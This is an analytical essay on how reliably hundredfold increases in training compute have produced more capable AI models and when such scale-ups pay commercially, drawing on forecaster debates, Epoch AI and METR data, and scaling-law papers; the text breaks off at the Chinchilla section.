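# How reliably hundredfold scale-ups make AI more capable, and when they pay

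## The argument and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more training data, and more money to pay for both. Carl Shulman, an adviser to the research funder Open Philanthropy, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that the computation researchers use for machine-learning systems has grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since the early 1950s, and that nearly half of that growth came after 2010.

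Some of the best-known language models were each a scale-up of about a hundredfold over the previous model. Forecasters argue that if each such scale-up produces a much more capable system, and that system earns enough to pay for the next scale-up, they can expect much more capable AI without predicting any scientific discovery. The strength of this argument depends on how reliably a hundredfold scale-up makes AI more capable, and on when a company has ordinary commercial reasons to pay for one.

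### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Large capability gains have usually followed hundredfold scale-ups.
2. Scale caused much of the gain, and the next scale-up will work too.
3. As AI earns more, buying the next scale-up becomes an ordinary investment decision: a purchase that a firm makes because it expects a return above its cost of capital, with no state direction and no strategic motive unrelated to profit.
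4. Developers can buy the inputs.

If all four hold, a forecaster can expect further large gains without assuming a breakthrough.

Everyone making this argument expects methods to keep changing, so "breakthrough" needs a careful definition. A usable test comes from a September 2021 debate between Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published that December as MIRI (2021). Ajeya Cotra, another participant, noted that the past trend in software progress already includes inventions such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. So extending the trend means expecting more inventions of about that size. In the exchange between Shulman and Yudkowsky, the evidence against the scaling view would be a huge kink in the error curves for automated programming or competition mathematics, caused by one local discovery with far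 more effect than the transformer had.

The premises can fail separately. Yudkowsky objected that the headlines would look the same if progress were 60% algorithms and 40% parameters, because the biggest models also tend to use the newest methods. The record of past gains can therefore be excellent even if the claim about their cause is wrong. An AI product can also make money without justifying a successor at many times the price, and a company with good reason to buy more chips may be unable to get enough of them.

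### Who made the argument, and who doubted it

In May 2020 the developer OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 117 times as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as its predecessor, GPT-2. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen took it as evidence for an unpopular idea, that simple learning algorithms become ever more intelligent if they get enough computation and varied enough data. Branwen had expected the returns to be tailing off by 100 billion parameters, but they were not tailing off at GPT-3's 175 billion. Branwen also considered the price trivial, because GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million to train, which is a lot for an academic laboratory but very little for a large company or a government. The essay argued for scaling up by another factor of 100 to 1,000. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that the first readers had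 mostly thought GPT-3 a disappointment for its size, and predicted that $10 million training runs would increasingly become a routine operating expense.

Shulman added to the commercial argument by comparing the size of markets with the cost of models. In 2021, he put American manufacturing at trillions of dollars, finance at over a trillion, software at close to half a trillion, and driving and warehouse logistics at hundreds of billions each, and he thought regulation left much of this open to automation. Yudkowsky put the cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million, more than double Branwen's figure, and the obvious next step at $120 million. Both sums are tiny compared with those markets. Shulman predicted that buyers of AI chips would get net economic value from them, and that spending on model size would keep rising, though more slowly than when a model cost under $1 million.

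In the later interview he extended the argument to training runs costing $100 billion. He said that a single percentage point of the search market is a billion-dollar matter to Google or Microsoft, and that large technology companies already spend roughly $100 billion on research and development over several years. Patel illustrated the loop with invented round numbers. A model costs $100 million to train and brings in $500 million, which leaves $400 million to train the next one, which brings in $4 billion. This overstates the money available for the next model, because a company must first pay the direct cost of serving its customers. Research and training are paid for out of what remains, which is gross profit.

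Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used a version of the argument as a public case for investment in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that spending more appears to buy "continuous and predictable gains", and that the social and economic value of intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. OpenAI raises money on that claim, so it is better evidence of what developers believe than of what is true.

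Yudkowsky's doubts in 2021 were partly economic. He thought Shulman's survey of markets listed reasons for optimism without allowing for things going wrong, and he pointed to technologies that the world could already use but didn't, such as robotic cars in fenced-off cities. Shulman answered that historical growth already reflects a normal amount of folly, and that AI's economic impact would still be enormous after the usual discount. That answer works for long-run averages but helps less when one company is deciding on a very large purchase, because a two-year delay in revenue can turn a good investment into a bad one.

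Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argued from past results, including the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, "just a 100x scaleup". The Skeptic replied that developers were running out of good text and that the popular tests mostly measure memorization. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work) by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. A more recent doubt concerns reinforcement learning, a different stage of training. According to a forum post, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that this stage yields relatively little learning for the computation it uses.

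### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large formula whose parameters start out as random numbers. Developers cut text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Learning some programming or physics helps the model predict the next token in a passage of code or a physics textbook.

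In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining, the model attempts whole tasks, such as writing a proof or a piece of software, and the training program rewards successful attempts. As Patel explained through the Believer, this only becomes practical once the pretrained model occasionally succeeds. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the program has something to reward. The success rate then rises, and developers can move on to longer tasks.

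Inference means using the finished model. Every answer takes computation, and a model that reasons at length before answering takes much more. A developer pays for a training run once but keeps paying for inference compute, and that cost grows with the number of customers.

The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training compute means the total FLOP in the final training run, leaving out the experiments beforehand and the use afterwards. For pretraining a short rule gives a good estimate:

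training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

When the model makes its guess, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning 3,640 days of work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule fits RL less well, because the model must also generate all the attempts that the program scores.

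Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told the podcast AXRP in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) that training compute is the best measure of scale his group had found, and one of the best predictors of performance. Training compute for notable models was then growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years. Sevilla added that performance doesn't depend on compute alone, because researchers also keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference date.

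Shulman and Yudkowsky made this kind of calculation in 2021 for a successor to GPT-3 arriving two years after it. Yudkowsky assumed a tenfold increase in spending and a fourfold gain from better algorithms and lower costs, for a total of 40. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months, which is a gain of slightly less than threefold over two years, and Yudkowsky lowered the total to 30. On a logarithmic scale, spending would still account for about two-thirds of that thirtyfold gap between the models, but only because the assumed increase in spending was so large. Shulman later warned against treating algorithmic progress as independent of scale, since researchers with more hardware can run more experiments and find better methods.

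### A hundredfold increase in what?

Any claim about a "100x" scale-up has to include which input grew, because people use the term for compute, data and spending, which are far from interchangeable. Branwen's 117-fold jump was in parameters. Yudkowsky suspected that enthusiasts switch between measures after the fact to make the trend look smooth. His example was the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such a model can make headlines for having ten trillion parameters even if its training used a modest amount of compute. Shulman and Cotra agreed that scaling forecasts did not cover that case, because the experiments behind them had held the model design fixed.

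Under balanced scaling, developers put half of any increase in compute (counted in orders of magnitude) into more parameters and half into more data. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, a hundredfold increase in compute means about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Money follows a different path, because chips improve. Shulman cited an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years. If that holds for four years, a dollar buys four times as much at the end, and the conversions come out like this:

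| Hundredfold increase in | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Spending on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10× | 10× | 100× | 25× |
| Training data | 100× | 100× | 10,000× | 2,500× |
| Spending | 20× | 20× | 400× | 100× |

These are illustrations, and the spending column would be wrong if a chip shortage raised prices. But they show how easily two people can misunderstand each other. Patel's Skeptic held that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 10³⁵ FLOP. That was nine orders of magnitude more compute than the largest models of 2023 had used, and training it would require five orders of magnitude more data than developers seemed to have. Balanced scaling predicts roughly this difference between the two shortfalls, and a reader who hears only "five orders of magnitude" will badly underestimate the compute needed.

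### What counts as a large gain

Prediction error, or loss, measures how badly a model guesses the next token, and is the measure closest to the training process. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The part that more compute and data can still remove is called the reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size or data. Forecasts of loss have done very well. OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. But customers don't pay for lower loss, and, as Patel's Skeptic observed, models already guess the next token better than people do.

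Performance on tests and tasks is closer to what people mean by capability, but the result depends heavily on which test is used. In late 2023 the leading models appeared to match or beat the average person on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real software problems, GPT-4 scored 1.7%. The scale-ups up to that point had therefore produced an enormous gain on the exam but almost none yet on software repairs. Yudkowsky worried in 2021 that test scores might stay on trend while the next model seemed hardly smarter in conversation. Shulman replied that human impressions had so far tracked the benchmarks closely, and he expected that to continue.

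Economic value can lag far behind test scores and then rise suddenly. Shulman's example was driving. If a car's software has ten times the human accident rate, insurance cancels out everything the owner saves by not paying a driver, and even a big improvement earns nothing if the software is still less safe than a human driver. The premise about investment depends on economic value, because a lower loss does not by itself bring in money to buy chips.

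"Usually", "reliably" and "predictably" mean different things when applied to scale-ups. "Usually" describes how often they have worked in the past. "Reliably" means that failures are rare enough for someone to commit money before seeing the result. "Predictably" adds that a forecaster can give the size of the gain in advance, on a stated measure. GPT-3's improvement was only partly predictable. Its loss fell about as far as earlier curves had indicated, but its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt surprised nearly everyone, and according to Branwen the standard benchmarks gave little indication of how good its writing would be.

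Yudkowsky complained that trend-followers gain a little credit each time a trend continues and lose much more when it stops. Shulman said in 2021 that scaling laws had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude, which made him fairly sure of "the next couple" but not at all sure of ten more. A couple of orders of magnitude is one hundredfold scale-up, and by Patel's count the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 already covered it. Confidence in later scale-ups has to rest on later evidence.

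## How often hundredfold scale-ups have been followed by large gains

We can test whether large gains have usually followed hundredfold scale-ups by listing the scale-ups and counting how many worked. The list is short and relies on outside estimates, because developers rarely publish how much computation a training run took.

OpenAI made one of the best-known sets of estimates of training compute in 2018. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the days they ran, and usually assumed they worked at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI now keeps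 a much larger database, which covers more than 3,700 models according to its *AI scaling*.

### The cases

The compute figures below come from those two groups. For the first two steps only the parameter counts are firm.

| Step | Input | Before | After | Ratio | Time | What the newer system could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 13× (compute perhaps 100×) | 8 months | Write coherent paragraphs and attempt tasks without special training |
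| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117× | 15 months | Pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67× | 34 months | Score about 86% on MMLU exam questions, up from about 44% |
| Images: AlexNet to Xception | Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 900× | 4 years | Label photographs with about a third of the errors |
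| Translation: Seq2Seq to Google's 2016 system | Training compute (FLOP) | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²¹ | 900× | 2 years | Replace the older software behind Google Translate |
| Games: DQN to AlphaGo Zero | Training compute (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 65 million× | 4 years | Play Go better than any human, without studying human games |
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10²³ | 300,000× | 5 years | Not comparable: one labels photographs, the other plays Go |

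When people talk about hundredfold scale-ups, they usually mean the three steps between successive GPT models, but the ratios for those steps are less certain than the round figure of 100 suggests. From GPT-1 to GPT-2, the parameters grew 13-fold and the training text about eightfold, from roughly 5 gigabytes of books to 40 gigabytes of web pages. Compute therefore grew about 100-fold if both models went through their text equally often, but OpenAI never said how many times GPT-2 went through its text. The exact compute ratio from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is unknown for the same reason, though it is probably near 100 because GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters.

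The evidence for the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is better. Epoch AI puts training compute at 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a ratio of 67. It worked out GPT-4's figure from the hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision in its list of the largest models. The "100x" in Patel's debate was therefore somewhat high, but the difference is small on a logarithmic scale, since 67 is about 1.8 orders of magnitude and 100 is 2.

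In image recognition, much of the improvement came before compute had grown a hundredfold. ResNet, a 2015 design whose shortcut connections let researchers train far deeper networks, used about 20 times AlexNet's compute and had already removed most of the errors. The 900× figure for Xception should also be lowered, because OpenAI counted a 30-day run that Google's researchers did on a private image collection. Their run on the standard contest photographs took about three days, which lowers the ratio to about 90.

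OpenAI had to make a rougher estimate for translation. Google's production system trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much text as the version in the published paper but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times the compute. OpenAI used the geometric mean, about 32. Across the full range, the production system could have used about 280 to 2,800 times as much compute as Seq2Seq, an earlier translation network.

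The games row covers nearly four successive hundredfold scale-ups, and the task changed from simple Atari video games (DQN) to Go (AlphaGo Zero). AlphaGo Zero is also hard to compare with other systems. Epoch AI leaves it and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of its preferred trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

OpenAI's headline figure, a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, amounts to about 2.7 hundredfold scale-ups in five years. It is good evidence of how fast researchers were willing to raise compute, but it is nearly useless for judging how much capability improves with compute, because AlexNet labels photographs, AlphaGo Zero plays Go, and no common test measures both.

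That leaves five comparisons in which the task stayed roughly the same: three in general language modelling, one in images and one in translation. All five show a large gain.

### Where results came late

Self-driving cars improved as their driving data, crudely measured in miles, grew a hundredfold in ten years, but progress was slower than Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected. In 2012 he expected ordinary people to have access to self-driving cars within five years. By mid-2015 Google's cars had driven a million miles autonomously, with a person ready to take over. In July 2025 the project, now called Waymo, passed 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and it now carries paying passengers in several American cities. General Motors put more than $10 billion into a rival, Cruise, and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

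Waymo counts as a success for a forecaster who allowed ten years, but not for an investor who needed a product in five. Cruise failed on either schedule. Miles are also a poor measure of training data because most of them are uneventful, and neither company has published the training compute needed to calculate a proper ratio. Still, self-driving shows that very large increases in data and money can go on for years without producing the reliability customers will pay for, which is the threshold Shulman described for driving.

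Robotics has no published ratio either, but general-purpose models provide an indirect test. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, the compute in the largest known training run rose about 1,600-fold. For a long time, this growth did little for robotics. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both leading models in September 2026, scored 29.8% and 27.6% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2, released a few months after 5.1, scored 64.9%, and its skill extended to tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it on.

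Factory results are starting to appear too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The job was narrow, and the model still failed about once in 25 attempts. Neither company has said how much more compute its new model used, so we can't list these gains in the table as results of a scale-up. But they make it hard to call robotics a permanent failure. Its gains seem to have arrived years after the same growth in compute transformed language models.

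### How long a hundredfold takes

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. The time to a hundredfold follows directly:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln 5 = 4.605 ÷ 1.609 ≈ 2.9

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is 4× to 6× a year, so a hundredfold increase takes between 2.6 and 3.3 years. Among the five largest models at any time, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which equals two successive hundredfold scale-ups.

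The pace of hundredfold scale-ups has varied a lot. OpenAI found that from 1959 to 2012 the compute used in notable systems doubled about every two years, so a hundredfold increase took more than 13 years. After 2012 the doubling time fell to 3.4 months, and a hundredfold increase took less than two years. Epoch AI later found that growth at the frontier had slowed to about 4.2× a year after 2018. Including the two AlphaGo systems lowers that estimate to 3.3× a year because they raise the starting point.

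The trend has predicted compute well. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 would give a largest model of 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, and 5× a year would give 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 came out that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute kept growing 5× a year from GPT-4, a model with a hundred times its compute, about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would come out by January 2026.

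### The missing step after GPT-4

No public source documents a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known. That is 24 or 25 times GPT-4's compute, depending on how GPT-4's figure is rounded, or about 70% of the way to a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

Even this number is uncertain. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million. It warns that the figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In one of those statements, xAI said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

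Larger runs may exist, since some data centers are big enough for them. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to more than double that by the end of 2026. A company that used one of these sites to train only one model for three months could therefore approach or exceed a hundredfold increase over GPT-4. Most companies, however, also want the chips for experiments and for serving customers.

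Developers now disclose less. Epoch AI's tables give no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so evidence of a giant model is indirect. For example, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) remarked that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on factual questions suggests it is larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Known costs have also grown by less than a hundredfold. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, estimates that the price of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

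Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown nearly a hundredfold since 2023. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure that year and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to $40 billion a year, or about 92 times as much. Its models improved enormously over the same period. But this money also pays for experiments and for running models for customers, so it can't be compared with the cost of GPT-4's final training run.

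### What happened to capability meanwhile

Tests that models find hard in one year become too easy a few years later, which makes long comparisons difficult. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by combining many benchmarks. As Epoch AI explains, each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

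Here *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates these together from the scores of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. A hard benchmark can then separate two strong models even if both get full marks on an easy one. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

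Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 126. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Globaia, which charts the same data, has since put the highest score at 174, but it gives GPT-4 122 rather than 126. Since September 2024, the record for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

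METR, a research group that tests how well models carry out long tasks, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that same month, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 250 times GPT-4's. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

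The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then mean a horizon about 27 times as long, while METR's January figures make it about 60 times as long. Epoch AI also found that both sped up in 2024, with a 90% acceleration in its index in April and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October. Three of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI checked had accelerated. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. That index had only about a year of earlier data.

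Capability rose steeply during a period with no documented hundredfold scale-up in training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 126 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 149 |
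| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Not published | Unknown | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not published | Unknown | 166 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, used less than half of GPT-4's compute according to Epoch AI and scores 23 points higher. It roughly matches Grok 4, which was released nine months earlier and used about 50 times as much compute. Its score may be somewhat inflated, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. But it would take a great deal of tuning to explain a gap of that size.

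Grok 4 is the closest recent example of a disappointing scale-up. Its pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller contemporaries such as Claude Opus 4, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* pointed out. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method. Grok 4 was still a very large advance over GPT-4, so a forecaster comparing it with the previous generation sees a success. A customer choosing between the models on sale in August 2025 might instead see $490 million spent on a model about as good as its competitors.

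This is consistent with the first premise, which is only that gains follow scale-ups, but it makes the premise less informative. If AI was going to improve a great deal in any three-year period, nearly every hundredfold scale-up that took three years would be followed by a large gain, whatever the extra compute contributed.

### How much five successes are worth

There is a standard way to turn a short run of successes into a probability. Suppose a hundredfold scale-up has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of producing a large gain, and that before looking at any cases every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After five successes in five independent cases, the weight on each value of *p* is proportional to *p*⁵. The chance that the next case succeeds is the average of *p* under those weights, which works out as (1/7) ÷ (1/6) = 6/7, or 86%. This is Laplace's rule of succession.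 For *s* successes in *n* cases it gives

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Five cases in the table fit this description, so a forecaster could estimate an 86% chance that the next scale-up will be followed by large gains. Nearly every assumption behind that estimate is doubtful, and most of the doubts are reasons to lower it.

The weakest assumption is that the cases are independent. OpenAI trained all three of the later GPT models, and each used the same basic design and training task as the one before. If scaling up a transformer that predicts text works at all, it will probably work three times in a row, so the second and third successes add little evidence to the first. If the GPT steps count as one case, there are three successes in three cases, and the rule gives 4/5. Translation and image recognition also depended on neural networks running on graphics chips in the same few years. If all five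 cases reflect one discovery, that deep learning benefits from scale, the rule gives only 2/3.

When cases are partly correlated, statisticians sometimes calculate an effective number of observations, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between cases. With five cases and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Putting 1.7 successes in 1.7 cases into Laplace's rule gives about 73%, compared with 86% for five independent successes and 50% for no cases at all. The approximation is rough, but it shows how much correlation weakens the evidence.

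Counting the two slow fields, self-driving and robotics, as failures also lowers the figure. There would then be five successes in seven cases, and the rule would give 6/9, or 67%. Treating the two fields as merely late would leave the figure unchanged or even raise it.

The way these cases were collected also probably leaves out failed scale-ups. Epoch AI includes a model in its list of notable systems if it improved on the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations, had historical importance or had very many users. A model that used a hundred times as much compute as its predecessor but was no better would probably meet none of these conditions, and its developer would have little reason to write about it. For its 2018 data, OpenAI similarly chose relatively well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time.

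Unpublished failures can make scaling look much more reliable than it is. Suppose that hundredfold scale-ups succeed 60% of the time, and that developers publish every success but only one failure in five. Out of 100 scale-ups, the public record would show 60 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 88%. The chance that five published cases picked at random were all successes would be about 53%, compared with about 8% if every failure were published. A perfect record in five cases would therefore be unsurprising if most failures went unpublished, even if scale-ups succeeded only 60% of the time.

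The number of hidden failures is hard to estimate. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth may be one run that went badly, though it used only about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute, far short of a hundredfold scale-up. Epoch AI's list of the largest models still shows it as in training. The smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, came out in April 2025 and have scores on the capability index, but Behemoth has none. A year later Meta released a different flagship, Muse Spark. Outsiders know about Behemoth because Meta announced it in advance, and a developer that kept quiet until the end could hide a failed run completely. But a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars needs so many chips and so much power that a long series of secret failures at that size seems unlikely. Selective reporting probably distorts the record more for the small, cheap experiments of the 2010s.

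The compute estimates can add to the bias, because Epoch AI derives some of them from capability. When a developer publishes nothing useful, Epoch AI works out from the model's test scores how much compute a typical model would need to match them. In its own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such an estimate to show that more compute brings better scores would be circular. The GPT-3 to GPT-4 ratio avoids this problem because neither figure comes from test scores, but the estimates for Claude 3 Opus and several other well-known models on the list do.

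Methods also changed in every row of the table. Xception and ResNet were new designs, and Google's translator had features that Seq2Seq lacked. The transformer, which OpenAI listed separately as a result that used modest compute, is the clearest example of a new method that mattered without a scale-up. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper whose training run took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a nine-hundredth of what Google's translation system had needed the year before and no more than Seq2Seq had used in 2014. That run has no row in a table of scale-ups, though all three GPT steps depend on the transformer. The cases can show that large gains followed scale-ups, but separating the effects of compute and methods requires experiments that vary one while holding the other constant.

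Each scale-up starts from a larger base than the last, and is likely to meet shortages of text, chips or money that earlier ones came nowhere near. Laplace's rule also does not account for this, because it assumes the next scale-up has the same underlying chance of success as the earlier ones. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, compute grew by roughly a million times over three steps. Beyond GPT-4, the public record contains about two-thirds of one more step, taken by a single company, and the resulting model was no better than rivals that had used far less compute.

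## What scaling laws predict for a hundredfold increase in pretraining

Scaling-law experiments separate the effect of compute from that of new methods, at least for pretraining. Researchers choose one model design, train dozens or hundreds of versions that differ only in size and amount of training data, and fit a curve to their prediction errors. If the curve stays smooth over many orders of magnitude, forecasters have a reason beyond a few famous cases to expect the next hundredfold increase to work. They can also use the curve to predict how large the improvement will be. But the curve measures improvement in prediction error, which is much less closely tied to useful ability than to compute.

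### The first curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied how error falls as training data grows. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, took strong models for translation, language modelling, image labelling and speech recognition. It trained them on slices of their usual data, roughly doubling the slice each time and enlarging the model to suit. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, once the models had enough data to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

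error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)

Here *m* is the number of training examples, *a* is a constant for the problem, and *b* sets how steeply the error falls. Under a power law, multiplying the data by 100 always cuts the error by the same proportion, whether the starting point is a thousand examples or a billion. The exponents that the team measured work out like this:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent *b* | Fall in error from 100× the data |
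|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 26% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 35% |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 45% |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 75% |
| Labelling photographs | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 76% |

Language modelling, which the scaling argument now mostly relies on, gained the least. Earlier theorists had expected exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues couldn't explain why the measured ones were so much smaller. They also found that a better model design lowered the whole curve but hardly changed the exponent. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words, for example, had almost exactly the same exponent.

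The regularity is a little less impressive because it depended partly on retuning. On the largest slices, errors tended to drift above the curve, which the team took as a sign that it had tuned the training badly. More tuning usually closed much of the gap. This approach is reasonable for small models, which researchers can retrain as often as they like. But a developer can usually afford its largest run only once, so a scale-up can miss its curve simply because the developer chose the wrong settings.

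Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar work on transformers and added compute to the list of inputs. Most of them worked at OpenAI. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When a developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data, they found,

*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.050

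where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. It predicts that a hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.050), or 0.79, which is a fall of 21%. The shape of the network mattered very little. The team could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

Taken literally, this formula implies that the loss can fall to zero, which is impossible. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve must flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data. They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times as much compute would train a model with about 29 times as many parameters on only 3.5 times as much text.

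### The Chinchilla formula

The advice about bigger models turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

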